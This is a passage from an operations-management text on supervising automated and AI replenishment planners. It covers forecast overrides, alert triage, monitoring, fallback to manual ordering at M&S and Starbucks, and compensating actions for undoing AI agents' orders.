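In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software produced each forecast, and staff could change it if they expected something unusual, such as a promotion. The researchers compared both versions with actual sales. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large changes helped more than small ones, which often made the forecast worse. Lowering a forecast helped more often than raising it.

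An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives more detail. Three manufacturers changed 61% to 92% of their monthly forecasts, while a retailer changed 8% to 14% of its weekly ones. The errors below are medians, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Change | Software's error | Error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
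|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers raised the forecast | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers lowered it | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer raised the forecast | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer lowered it | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, they doubled the typical error. Half of these changes went in the wrong direction, and about a third went too far. One cause was optimism, and another was that staff often entered the amount they wanted to stock rather than the amount they expected to sell.

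Raising a forecast just to be safe is expensive when the forecast feeds an ordering rule. If a buyer raises the water-filter forecast from 100 a day to 110, the extra 210 filters nearly double the chain's safety stock. A buyer who wants more protection should change the safety factor instead, so that everyone can see the decision.

Medians also don't show how large the worst mistakes are. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but increased the average error from 29.1% to 39.6%, because a few changes were far too large.

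Banning small changes did not improve forecasts when the researchers tested it on data they had set aside. Without the smallest half of the changes, the manufacturers' average error on lowered forecasts rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many of the small reductions had been right. Halving every upward change helped more. At the retailer, this reduced the average error on raised forecasts from 47.7% to 38.5%, although the software's unchanged forecasts had an average error of 30.3%.

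More recent evidence is less favourable to overrides. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that overrides typically helped for only just over half of the products. They found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which drew on a survey of 149 forecasters, had already concluded that many organisations would forecast better if they limited overrides.

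### Changing an order

A forecast is fairly easy to judge afterwards. An order is harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened with a different one.

Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. They appear to have been accounting for the work of handling goods in the store, which the replenishment software left out, so the changes counted as mistakes by the software's own measure. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. If staff keep making the same override for a good reason, the company should probably add that reason to the planner.

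Other habits are harder to justify. According to *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, staff sometimes reduce the software's proposed order after a product has run out. The explanation is censorship bias, which means that staff treat recorded sales as total demand even though the records leave out lost sales. The smaller order makes another shortage more likely, and the low sales that follow seem to justify the reduction.

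Managers can also err in the other direction. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* describes a May 2026 report on American grocers, in which store managers overrode AI orders for fruit and vegetables because they feared empty shelves. A company that blames managers for empty shelves but not for wasted food encourages these overrides, and a better forecast won't remove that incentive.

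Managers may also change when an order goes out. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that managers repeatedly postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended. A log that records only changed quantities would miss these decisions, so delays should also be logged as overrides.

### Two experiments with opposite results

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. Merchants' overrides of the retailer's decision software reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. This makes sense, since software has little history to learn from when a product is new.

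A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that overrides increased profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation. Here, merchants changed the forecast that went into the software, which then made the stocking decision.

That difference may explain much of the contrast. If a buyer adds 100 filters to tonight's order, the order-up-to rule counts them tomorrow and orders 100 fewer, so she has only moved a purchase forward by a day. If she changes the forecast instead, the rule uses her information in every later order and combines it with the lead time. But these were separate experiments, and other differences between them could also have affected the results.

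The benefits were also very uneven. In a web appendix covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants, Kesavan and colleagues show that the 20% of products with the highest total margins produced about 97% of the net gain. In three of the lower-margin tenths of products, the merchants' changes reduced profits. The merchants overrode the forecasts for about 80% of established products, whether margins were high or low. They could have left most of the low-margin forecasts alone and used the time for other work.

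The appendix also explains how a well-informed person can make a forecast worse. Every change brings in some of the person's own guesswork, and any useful information has to outweigh it:

change in error variance = variance of the person's changes + 2 × covariance of those changes with the software's errors

If the software's errors have a variance of 900 and a buyer adds or subtracts 10 units at random, her changes have a variance of 100 and are unrelated to the errors, so the total variance rises to 1,000. She has to correct the software's errors often enough to make up for the added 100. In the experiment, the merchants added 2,361 to the variance through their own variation but removed 4,130 by offsetting the software's errors, a net reduction of about 1,770.

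These results may not apply to a grocer. The decisions were apparently about which stores should stock each part, and only about a tenth of the combinations of part and store had any sales. If a merchant knows that a car model is becoming common in one town, that information is worth waiting for. People have fewer chances to add such local knowledge to a supermarket's daily milk order.

A reasonable policy is to make overrides easy for new products and for known events, such as a customer's closure. For established products with low margins, staff should have to give a reason and an end date. Three of the four companies in the 2006 study had a field for notes, but Fildes and colleagues found that the forecasters could not use their notes to explain past changes. If staff instead chose from a short list of reasons, the company could check later which reasons were any good.

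### Trusting the planner too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject software after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still does better than the person. The same buyer can show both tendencies, even in one morning.

Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes some of the best evidence of aversion to AI in planning. McKinley, Brau and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments and studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. Managers responded mainly to how well a system performed, which is sensible, but they reacted more strongly to errors from AI and made larger changes to forecasts when it performed poorly.

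The 2006 forecasting study shows signs of both problems. The retailer's staff left about 50,000 forecasts unchanged, even though repeating the previous week's sales would have given a lower average error (17.5%, against 19.3%). They also doubled the typical error of the forecasts they raised. Lack of time could explain the unchanged forecasts just as well as excessive trust does, since staff can't examine every product each week.

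Both problems can come from choosing the wrong orders to check. A buyer with 1,500 orders approves nearly all of them because nearly all are fine. The few she changes are for products she remembers, perhaps because one ran out last month and a store manager shouted at her, but that is weak evidence that tonight's order is wrong. She needs a better way to find the bad orders, and telling her to change how much she trusts the planner won't help much.

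In the design that Supply Chain Management Review described, human planners receive a short alert with the recommended action, its costs and a confidence level. This saves time, but they see an answer before they have looked at the problem. For a sample of alerts, the company could hide the recommendation until they have chosen a quantity themselves.

### A queue of 1,039 alerts

Companies usually use an automatic rule to flag suspicious orders for a person to review. Suppose a company places 50,000 orders a day and 50 are seriously wrong. If the rule catches 40 of those but also flags 2% of the other 49,950, or 999, then only 40 of the 1,039 flagged orders are seriously wrong.

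share of alerts that are real = wrong orders flagged ÷ all orders flagged = 40 ÷ 1,039

Under 4% of the alerts are real. Checking them all at five minutes each takes about 87 hours a day, which is full-time work for 11 people, and ten wrong orders still go out unnoticed.

A rule that caught all 50 wrong orders would raise the share of real alerts only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the rule flagged 0.5% of sound orders instead of 2%, the queue would shrink to 290 alerts and take 24 hours to review. But a less sensitive rule will probably miss more of the wrong orders.

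With six reviewers instead of 11, the company would fall behind by more than 460 alerts a day, and the backlog would grow as it did at HP. The reviewers would also be under pressure to release orders quickly. A reviewer who releases every order unread is right 96% of the time, so the queue encourages automation bias.

### Ranking alerts by what they could cost

The company can reduce the work by asking what it would lose if it left an alert until later:

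cost of waiting = chance the order is wrong × (cost of correcting it later − cost of correcting it now)

For example, a company may have a $20,000 order for printed boxes that the supplier will start making tonight. If there is a 10% chance that the order is wrong, and waiting would add $12,000 to the cost of correcting it, the expected cost of waiting is $1,200. If the supplier instead accepts free cancellations until Friday, waiting until Thursday costs nothing, and the extra days of sales may show whether the order was right.

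The 1,039 alerts might divide like this, though the split is invented:

| Type of order | Alerts | Wrong orders | What the company does | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly and hard to cancel | 120 | 16 | Holds it until somebody has checked it | 10 |
| Costly, but free to cancel for two days | 180 | 9 | Sends it and checks it within two days | 15 |
| Cheap | 739 | 15 | Sends it and checks one in 20 | 3 |

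The daily work falls from 87 hours to 28, and only 10 of those hours must be worked before the orders go out. The company accepts that most of the 15 cheap mistakes will go through. If each costs $100, the company loses up to $1,500 a day. Checking all 739 cheap alerts would cost more, about $1,850 a day for 62 hours of work at $30 an hour.

Releasing small flagged orders unchecked works only if their errors don't add up to a large loss. One wrong case size can affect hundreds of small orders every night, so the software should group alerts that share a supplier, data file or recent change. A reviewer can then correct one record instead of opening 200 alerts. The company should also cap the total value of flagged orders that it releases unchecked.

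### What to monitor, and who responds

An exception rule applies to each order separately, so it can miss a problem that builds slowly. The table shows what else a company might watch. The thresholds are examples, and each company should adjust them using its own records.

| Measure | What sets off the alarm | Who acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | A shop's sales file is missing, or has under half the usual records for that weekday | The data engineer on duty holds the affected orders | Before that night's orders leave |
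| Forecast bias | A product group's forecasts are 10% above or below sales over four weeks | The forecasting manager | Two working days |
| Order size | A week's orders for a product are more than double the recent weekly average | The product's buyer | Before the next order leaves |
| Worst outcomes | One order costs more than $5,000 to put right | The head of supply planning | The same day |
| Supplier complaints | A supplier reports a duplicate or a strange quantity | The supplier's buyer, who can pause its orders | One hour |
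| Override results | One team's changes have made forecasts worse for two months | The head of supply planning | The next monthly review |
| Unreviewed exceptions | More arrive than staff clear for two days running, or a held order is about to miss its deadline | The queue supervisor | The same day |

Each person who may overrule the planner needs a deputy, because planners often send orders at night. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Holding an expensive order for boxes may be the safest default, but holding an order for milk leaves the shelf empty, so the system could repeat last week's quantity instead.

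Forecast bias is the total forecast minus total sales, divided by total sales. If the forecast is 100 filters a day and the shops sell 90, the bias is 11%. When daily sales vary as much as the filters' do, a gap that size in one product over four weeks could be chance. If 100 products show the same gap, something is probably wrong. The calculation should exclude days when a product was out of stock.

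The alarm for order size uses weekly totals because a sound planner can triple a daily order, as the order-up-to rule did when demand for filters rose by 10%. Over that week, the rule ordered 980 filters instead of 700, which is well below double. A typing error that adds a zero to one order would still set off the alarm, though a fixed limit on each order should stop it sooner.

The worst outcomes are worth examining separately because averages can reassure people for too long, as they did in the Beer Game. Supplier complaints are also useful, because a supplier who receives two identical orders may notice the mistake before anyone inside the company does. Somebody should be available to take those complaints.

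To measure overrides of forecasts, the company has to keep the planner's original figure:

value of an override = error of the planner's forecast − error of the changed forecast

If the planner forecasts 100, the buyer changes it to 130 and customers buy 110, the error rises from 10 to 20. The override's value is therefore −10, even though the buyer was right that demand would be higher. To measure the value of overrides on orders, the company can block them on a random selection of products and compare total costs with those of products where overrides are allowed.

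How often people override the planner is also informative. JD.com's managers chose products for the trial in *ORPR* partly by their "automation rate", the share of the model's decisions that the company adopted. A sudden fall in this rate can mean staff have noticed a fault, while a rate of 100% for months may mean nobody is checking the decisions. Like Target Canada's in-stock figures, the automation rate shouldn't become a performance goal.

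### Checking the rule and its reviewers

In the 50,000-order example, the company knows about the 40 wrong orders in its queue but not about the ten that the rule missed. To estimate how many wrong orders the rule misses, someone has to check a random sample of the orders that raised no alarm.

Such audits are a slow way to find individual mistakes. Of the 48,961 unflagged orders a day, ten are wrong. An employee who checks 100 a day spends more than eight hours on them and finds a wrong one about every seven weeks. The audits are mainly useful for detecting new faults that the rule wasn't designed to catch. If such a fault makes 1% of unflagged orders wrong, the same daily sample has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong order on the first day and an 87% chance within two days.

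The company can improve its chance of finding missed errors by checking large orders more often. Suppose five of the ten missed errors are among the 2,000 largest orders. An employee who checks a sample of 100 of those orders each day would find one error about every four days. Each error found represents about 20 among the large orders, because the employee checked one in 20 of them.

The company can plant errors to test the people who review alerts, just as it can to test buyers during the approval stage. If it planted five a day, it would have 100 results after 20 working days. If reviewers caught 80 of them, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. At an 80% catch rate, they would catch about 20 of the 25 wrong orders in the two costly groups and miss about five.

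The planted orders should resemble past failures, including duplicates, wrong case sizes and quantities with an extra zero. An order for a million filters is too obvious to test much. A reviewer who releases the bad orders may be trusting the planner too much. It also helps to plant unusual orders that are correct, such as a large one before a real promotion, because a reviewer who cancels them may be trusting the planner too little.

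Reviewers should know about these tests and see their results soon afterwards. If the company uses the results mainly to punish people, reviewers will learn to reject anything odd, which will delay sound orders.

### Approval of every order or supervision by exception

The best argument for having a person approve every order is that they can catch mistakes nobody thought to write a rule for. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca give two pricing examples in *Believing in Analytics*. Unsupervised software priced a textbook at $23 million, and another error priced thousands of products at £0.01, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. Fixed limits would have stopped both errors, but only if somebody had set them beforehand.

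Experimental evidence also supports approval. In the classroom experiment by Baek and colleagues, participants who saw a language model's recommendation and reasoning before choosing each order scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model alone. When the model placed the orders and participants could only give it advice every four periods, the score was 0.464. Participants were especially useful when shipments disappeared, because the model sometimes kept counting lost orders as stock on its way, and the participants ordered more.

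But each participant handled one product at a time, and there were only three products in all. A buyer with 1,500 orders can't give each one that much attention. The advice condition also differs slightly from supervision by exception, because participants stepped in on a fixed schedule rather than when an alarm went off. The researchers say better models or more frequent guidance could narrow the gap.

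In an experiment at a convenience-store chain, software recommended orders but managers made the final decisions. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, compared these stores with stores that received no recommendations. The recommendations improved service levels by 2.9% without extra stock, and managers spent less time ordering each day. So a company can gain a good deal from software without letting it order by itself. The experiment doesn't show whether full automation would have done better or worse.

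The strongest argument for supervision by exception is that people's attention is limited. Checking 50,000 orders a day for five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, or about 520 people. A quick glance at each would take far less time but make approval a formality. In the parts experiments, even careful attention could reduce profits when people spent it on mature or low-margin products. The online fashion retailer Zalando supervises prices by exception. Algorithms set the vast majority of them, while managers monitor the results and can step in, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe.

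Approving every order takes about four hours a day at a company with 50 daily orders, and is probably worth it, at least in the first year. A company with 50,000 has to be selective. It can require approval for new products and for costly orders that it can't cancel, and review the rest only when a rule flags them. This makes sense only if audits show that the rule catches most serious errors and planted orders show that reviewers are paying attention. If either result gets worse, the company should require approval for more orders.

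Supervision by exception also gives buyers little practice with ordinary orders, because they see only the strange ones. The daily figures don't show this, but the buyers will have to place all the ordinary orders themselves if the company switches the planner off.

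## Going back to manual work: Marks and Spencer, Starbucks and the limits of rollback

In the spring of 2025, a cyberattack led Marks & Spencer (M&S), a British food and clothing retailer, to shut down many of its systems. With almost no warning, its staff had to take over forecasting, ordering and replenishment by hand. No planner had made a mistake, so the case is evidence about the fallback, meaning the older system or manual process that takes over when a company switches its planner off.

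### Pen and paper at M&S

The attackers got in on 17 April by impersonating someone, and M&S noticed them two days later. The company's representatives told MPs in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. Much of the disruption came from M&S's own decision to take systems down, which its chairman, Archie Norman, defended as the right response.

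The shops stayed open, but their staff worked extra hours and used methods they had not used for 30 years. Nick Folland, the general counsel, advised other companies to "make sure that you can run your business on pen and paper". Norman said that banks pay for layers of back-up because they can't risk failing. A retailer can't afford so much spare capacity, so it depends on its staff to improvise.

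M&S had only just finished introducing a new forecasting and ordering system for food, according to Marks & Spencer's *Reshaping for Growth* (2025), so many of its staff should have remembered working without it. That probably helped when it went back to manual work. A company that has used an autonomous planner for five years will have fewer staff who remember working without one.

### What the manual months cost

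Food availability fell at first, and M&S reported that manual processes added waste and logistics costs. Food sales still rose by 7.8% in the six months to September, but the operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%, according to Marks & Spencer's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025). At the earlier margin, the food business would have earned about £140 million more. New taxes and levies explain some of that gap, but the company attributes most of it to markdowns and waste caused by dividing the available stock among shops by hand.

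Suppose one shop sells 60 sandwiches a day and another sells 140. If head office can't see their sales, it might send 100 to each. The first shop throws away 40, and the second turns away 40 customers. If head office sends 140 to both so that neither runs out, the first shop throws away 80. M&S said it had protected availability for customers, so some of its waste came from keeping the shelves full.

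Clothing and homeware sales fell by 16.4%, mainly because M&S stopped taking online orders from late April to early June. Norman estimated that each week without online trade cost about £10 million in profit. This loss came from closing the website, so it is weak evidence about the effects of ordering stock by hand.

In the second half of the year, M&S's food profit rose from about £280 million to £355 million, while clothing and homeware profit fell from roughly £233 million to £167 million, even though clothing and homeware sales were slightly higher than a year earlier. These profit figures are calculated from the company's half-year figures and Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026). M&S was still clearing excess seasonal stock, and the incident was still affecting availability. The damage to food profits had largely ended once the systems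 came back, but clothes that had missed their season were still losing money months later.

M&S's adjusted profit before tax fell by £210 million for the whole year, even with £100 million of insurance money, and the company reported £131 million of incident-related costs separately. A company that withdraws only a planner would avoid most of these losses and costs, because its website and ERP system would keep running.

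### Starbucks retires a counting tool

Starbucks went back to manual work by choice. In September 2025 it introduced Automated Counting in its North American coffeehouses. Employees held a tablet up to the shelves, and NomadGo's software counted the milk, syrups and other drink ingredients. NomadGo said the tool was going into more than 11,000 locations, could count up to eight times faster than people and was 99% accurate, according to Restaurant Technology News' *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug* (2026).

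About nine months later, Starbucks told staff in an internal newsletter seen by Reuters, "Starting today, Automated Counting will be retired". The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in* quotes the newsletter's instruction to count milk and drink ingredients the same way as everything else. Starbucks confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was moving to a single counting method.

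Accounts of the tool's accuracy differ. According to Food On Demand's summary, Reuters found that the tool occasionally miscounted or mislabelled products. TechRadar's *The thought behind it was great, but the execution was proving difficult* (2026) calls the errors frequent. It says the tool could not tell similar cartons of milk apart and missed a syrup bottle in Starbucks' own promotional video. Workers also complained that angling the tablet to get a reading took longer than entering the numbers themselves. Starbucks did not directly address the reported errors and said it wanted to standardise its counts. Without error rates for both methods, outsiders can't tell whether hand counts are more accurate.

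Even 99% accuracy might not have been enough. If each of 11,000 coffeehouses counts 40 products a day, a 1% error rate produces 4,400 wrong counts daily. If most of those errors involve similar cartons, the same few products will be miscounted repeatedly.

Starbucks could withdraw the tool quickly because a barista can correct yesterday's count by looking in the fridge. Its staff were already counting other products by hand, so they knew how to do without it. Orders are harder to reverse. Suppose the tool records 12 cartons of oat milk as almond milk. A recount fixes the error if nobody has ordered from that record. But if replenishment software has already used it, the software will have ordered too much oat milk and too little almond milk, and retiring the tool won't change those orders.

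### Authority, software and orders

A company that withdraws an autonomous planner has to revoke the planner's authority, restore software and data, and deal with the orders it has placed. Staff can revoke the authority in minutes by blocking the planner's user account in the ERP system, so that any new order fails. They also need to stop orders that the planner has prepared but the system has not yet sent, such as those waiting for a 10 p.m. transmission to suppliers.

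Restoring the software and data may take hours or days. The company needs dated copies of the planner, forecasts, settings and product data, and it restores the last ones made before the fault began. If a forecast went wrong on Tuesday and somebody noticed on Friday, Thursday's copy contains the same error.

However, the company shouldn't restore the whole ERP system to Monday, because that would erase the records of four days of sales, deliveries and purchase orders. Staff should restore only the planner's calculations and keep the record of what happened. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on AI agents that can change course while working, makes a similar distinction between an agent's accumulated information, which software can always discard, and its effects on the outside world, which software can only partly reverse.

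Dealing with orders already placed can take weeks because some goods are in production or on a lorry. The company has to offset the actions it can't undo with new ones, called compensating actions, such as cancelling, diverting or marking down goods.

### Sagas and compensating actions

Database researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s. A long transaction could hold on to parts of a database and delay many shorter transactions. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, so that other work could run between them. If the sequence can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps already completed.

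For example, a chain's software might order water filters, book a lorry and then try to reserve warehouse space. If the warehouse is full, the software cancels the lorry and then the filters. Working backwards avoids leaving a lorry booked for goods the chain has already cancelled.

A compensating transaction need not put everything back as it was. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns a purchase after the sale has triggered a replacement order to the supplier. The shop can refund the customer, but whether it should also cancel the replacement order depends on its policy, so no general method of reversing database entries can settle the question.

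AI agents make compensation harder because nobody knows in advance which steps they will take. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that logs each action an agent takes. When an action fails, the software retries it and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the matching undo actions, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".

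In one of the researchers' hardest tests, an agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. They had arranged for the third booking to fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers' method succeeded in two of three runs, while three rival methods succeeded in one of nine runs combined. With GPT-5.4, which the researchers chose for its stronger reasoning, all four methods failed in every run. Three runs per method are too few to compare the models, but a company can't assume that a more capable model will reliably undo its own work.

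If the software by Perera and colleagues finds no undo action, it treats the original action as having no side effects. A supplier that accepts cancellations only by phone would have no undo action listed, so the software could report a complete rollback while the order stood. In a separate test without the usual limits, a rival system performed 34,000 unnecessary undo actions. The researchers had needed to repair that system's published code, so the result is weak evidence against the original design. But it is a good reason to cap the number of orders that software can cancel, just as a company caps the number that software can place.

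Other recent designs include simpler precautions. In *AtomicFaaS* (2026), which concerns cloud software, the system logs each action before carrying it out. In a supply system, if a crash happened in between, staff would know that an order may have gone out and could ask the supplier. If the system logged the action afterwards, a crash could leave an order that nobody at the company knew about. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions beforehand by whether software can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a preview that shows the person starting a rollback what it will not undo.

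These precautions are still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Purchasing also needs expiry dates for undo actions, which a fixed list lacks, because a purchase order that the chain can cancel free of charge on Monday may be impossible to cancel two weeks later.

### A forecast that jumps to 150

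Suppose a data error raises the water-filter forecast from 100 a day to 150 while customers keep buying 100. The order-up-to level covers 21 days of demand, so it rises by 50 × 21, or 1,050 filters. With the safety stock unchanged, the planner places these orders:

| Evening | Forecast | Order-up-to level | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 100 | 2,327 | 100 |
| The error begins | 150 | 3,377 | 1,150 |
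| Every later evening until the correction | 150 | 3,377 | 100 |
| First ten evenings from the correction | 100 | 2,327 | 0 |
| Eleventh evening | 100 | 2,327 | 50 |
| Twelfth evening onwards | 100 | 2,327 | 100 |

The forecast stays 50% too high, but orders look normal after the first evening. Once stock on hand and on order has reached the new target, the planner only replaces what customers buy, so a buyer who starts checking order sizes on the second day will find nothing wrong.

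For the same reason, the chain has 1,050 filters too many whether somebody notices the error after one day or after thirty. But the longer the chain waits, the harder the order is to cancel.

A planner that ignores goods already on their way, as language models sometimes did in the Beer Game, would do more damage. If it ordered the forecast of 150 filters every evening, the chain would order 50 too many a day, or 2,000 over 40 days, and no single order would be large enough to attract attention.

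### Filters, fans and sandwiches

Filters keep well, so the chain can order less later and sell the surplus at full price. If storing and financing a $20 filter costs $5 a year, an error corrected the next evening costs about $83, even if the supplier refuses to cancel anything. An error corrected after 30 days costs about $500, which is a small loss on $21,000 of unwanted stock, provided that the warehouse has room for it.

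Mistakes are harder to correct with electric fans because demand ends with the summer. Suppose a fan also costs $20, but the chain can get only $8 for each one left over. If somebody corrects the forecast with four orders still to place, the chain can skip those orders and sell 400 of the surplus fans instead. It loses $12 on each of the other 650, or $7,800. If eleven orders remain, it can sell the whole surplus this way. Early detection is therefore worth most near the end of a season, when few orders remain to cut.

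Sandwiches arrive each morning, and the chain throws away any left at closing time. It orders one day's forecast each evening, so it wastes 50 sandwiches a day until somebody corrects the error. At $2 each, that comes to $100 a day, or $3,000 after 30 days. Unlike unsold filters, unsold sandwiches don't reduce later orders, because they are gone before the next order. But the losses stop the day after the correction. The results at M&S were similar, with food recovering quickly and seasonal clothing slowly.

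### The second shock to the supplier

The supplier first receives an order for 1,150 filters, which it may take as a sign of growth. If it hires extra workers or buys more plastic, it will be badly prepared when the chain corrects its stock by ordering nothing for ten days. Customers bought 100 filters a day throughout, so the planner caused both the large order and the pause that followed.

The chain can soften the second one by lowering the order-up-to level by 50 a day for 21 days, instead of by 1,050 at once. It orders 50 filters a day during that time, so the supplier can keep working at half its usual pace. At the storage cost above, this adds only about $75. Lowering the level gradually would make less sense for fans in August, when the chain needs to cut its stock as fast as it can.

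If the supplier agrees to cancel the extra 1,050 filters, somebody also has to remove them from the ERP system. Otherwise, the planner still counts them as on order and places no orders for ten days. The chain would end up 1,050 filters short, with a safety stock of only 227. If somebody removes them before the supplier has agreed, the planner goes back to ordering 100 a day and the surplus arrives anyway.

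### When to stop, and who decides

A rollback trigger needs a number and a scope. For the filters, the total on order is a better trigger than the size of one order. The total is normally about 2,000. The mistaken order raises it to about 3,050, where it stays until the goods arrive or the forecast is corrected. A limit of 2,500 on the total would give staff up to 20 days to notice the mistake, which order sizes show on only one evening.

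If only the filters exceed their limit, the company can stop the planner for filters alone. If 100 products exceed their limits on the same night, the company should stop the planner for every product that shares the suspect data file or software version.

A buyer or the employee on night duty should be able to pause orders without proving that something is wrong. A manager then decides by a fixed hour the next day whether to lift the pause or start the fallback. It is safer to require a second person for lifting a pause than for starting one, because whoever paused the orders may be under pressure to resume them. Nobody should be penalized for an honest false alarm, or staff will hesitate, as they did before Target's launch in Canada.

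But if a heatwave has really raised demand to 150, and a nervous manager mistakes the rise for an error and restores the forecast of 100, the order-up-to level will be 1,050 too low and the chain will run out. Before changing the forecast, somebody should compare it with recent till sales, and phone a few shops if the sales data looks doubtful.

Stopping the planner is worthwhile when:

chance of a fault × loss that stopping would prevent > cost of the fallback

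Suppose a fault at a grocer would cost $60,000 a day, and ordering by hand costs $6,000 a day in extra waste and overtime. Switching to manual ordering saves money if the chance of a fault is above 10%. If only 4% of alarms are real, as in the queue of 1,039 alerts, switching after every alarm would cost more than it saved. A two-hour pause before the orders go out might cost just $200 in staff time, so if two hours are enough to find a fault, pausing is worthwhile even when the chance of one is below 1%.

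A pause without a fallback can also do harm that nobody sees for weeks. If the chain orders no filters for two evenings, the missed deliveries will leave it with little safety stock about 20 days later. If it orders none on a third evening, some customers will probably have to go without filters. By the time stock runs low, the managers who ordered the pause may have concluded that it did no damage.

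### What to do with open orders

A company that stops a planner should not cancel everything the planner has ordered. Of the roughly 3,050 filters on order after the mistake, customers will need about 2,000 on the usual schedule. Cancelling them all would leave the shops with no deliveries for almost three weeks. The buyer has to find the surplus and ask what is still possible:

| Where the extra 1,050 filters are | What the chain can try | What it may still lose |
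|---|---|---|
| Ordered last night | Cancel them by phone | Little or nothing |
| In production | Reduce the quantity or postpone delivery | A fee, or the cost of materials |
| Made but not shipped | Postpone delivery or help find another buyer | Storage, or a discount |
| On a lorry | Send them to a warehouse with more room | Extra transport |
| In the chain's warehouse | Order less until they sell, return them or mark them down | Storage, or part of the price |

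Before the planner goes live, the company should ask each important supplier when production starts and how late it accepts changes. A buyer who has to find this out during an emergency may spend the last day for free cancellation working out whom to call. If the planner has placed hundreds of wrong orders, buyers should begin with those that have the most money at stake and the least time left to cancel.

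### Keeping people able to order

A company with 1,500 orders a day needs 15 buyers if each can work out 100 by hand. After several years with an AI planner, it might have four. They can handle 400 orders a day, so the company needs another method for the other 1,100.

The simplest fallback is an order-up-to rule that uses the last trusted forecasts. The company can run this rule every night without sending its orders, so staff notice if a data connection breaks. If the rule takes over, the four buyers can concentrate on new, promoted and perishable products, for which old forecasts are least reliable. If the stock records are wrong, the rule will fail too, and repeating last week's orders for a day or two may be safer.

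The company also has to rehearse manual ordering. Liam Byrne, who chaired the hearing, said that M&S had run scenario-planning workshops before the attack. People can use such workshops to decide who calls whom, but the workshops don't show whether a buyer can still work out 100 sensible orders before the evening deadline.

A better test is to have buyers order a random group of products themselves for one day each quarter, while the planner only records what it would have ordered. The company can time the work and investigate the largest differences between the two sets of orders. One day is too short to judge the orders by their results, but it gives buyers some practice. Comparing the orders also helps catch mistakes, so a buyer who orders 1,000 instead of 100 can correct it that afternoon.

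Companies should test the stop procedure at night as well. An employee could phone the person on duty at 2 a.m. and measure the time until the ERP system rejects a harmless test order. A rehearsal should also include restoring an earlier version of the planner from its stored copy, because an untested copy may be incomplete.

### Starting again

Norman told MPs that people expect to "change the fuse and turn the lights back on" when systems fail. M&S resumed home deliveries in June, but customers could not collect online orders from shops again until August. M&S at first banned remote work on its systems, which made them safer but slowed the recovery.

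A faulty planner should be easier to bring back, but the company needs to know what caused the error. It can then rerun the evening when the filter order went wrong, using the corrected planner and the same sales data, and check that the order is now 100. If nobody has found the cause, a few normal orders are weak evidence that the planner is fixed, since the faulty planner also produced normal orders from the second evening onwards.

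The buyers then have to make sure the ERP system lists every order placed during the fallback. *Always-On Agents* warns that software can repeat irreversible actions when it restarts. A planner could also duplicate orders that people placed. Suppose buyers phoned in orders for 100 filters a day for five days and recorded none of them. On its first evening back, the planner would order 600 filters, duplicating the 500 already on their way.

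A buyer should check the planner's first orders before they are sent. This returns the planner to the approval stage, from which it can regain its authority one product group at a time. This stage should last at least as long as the lead time, so that some of the new orders arrive before the buyer stops checking.

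## Accountability: Revlon's control failure and the law on automated orders

When an AI planner places an order without human approval, the company must still account for it to auditors, shareholders and the supplier. Revlon, the American cosmetics maker, had trouble satisfying its auditors in 2019, after a new ERP system disrupted its most important factory. The case concerns records and controls that any autonomous planner would depend on.

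### The launch at Oxford

Much of the detail comes from a shareholder lawsuit, *Lachman v. Revlon*. The federal judge Rachel Kovner summarised the shareholders' allegations and assumed they were true when deciding whether the suit could continue, so no court has tested them.

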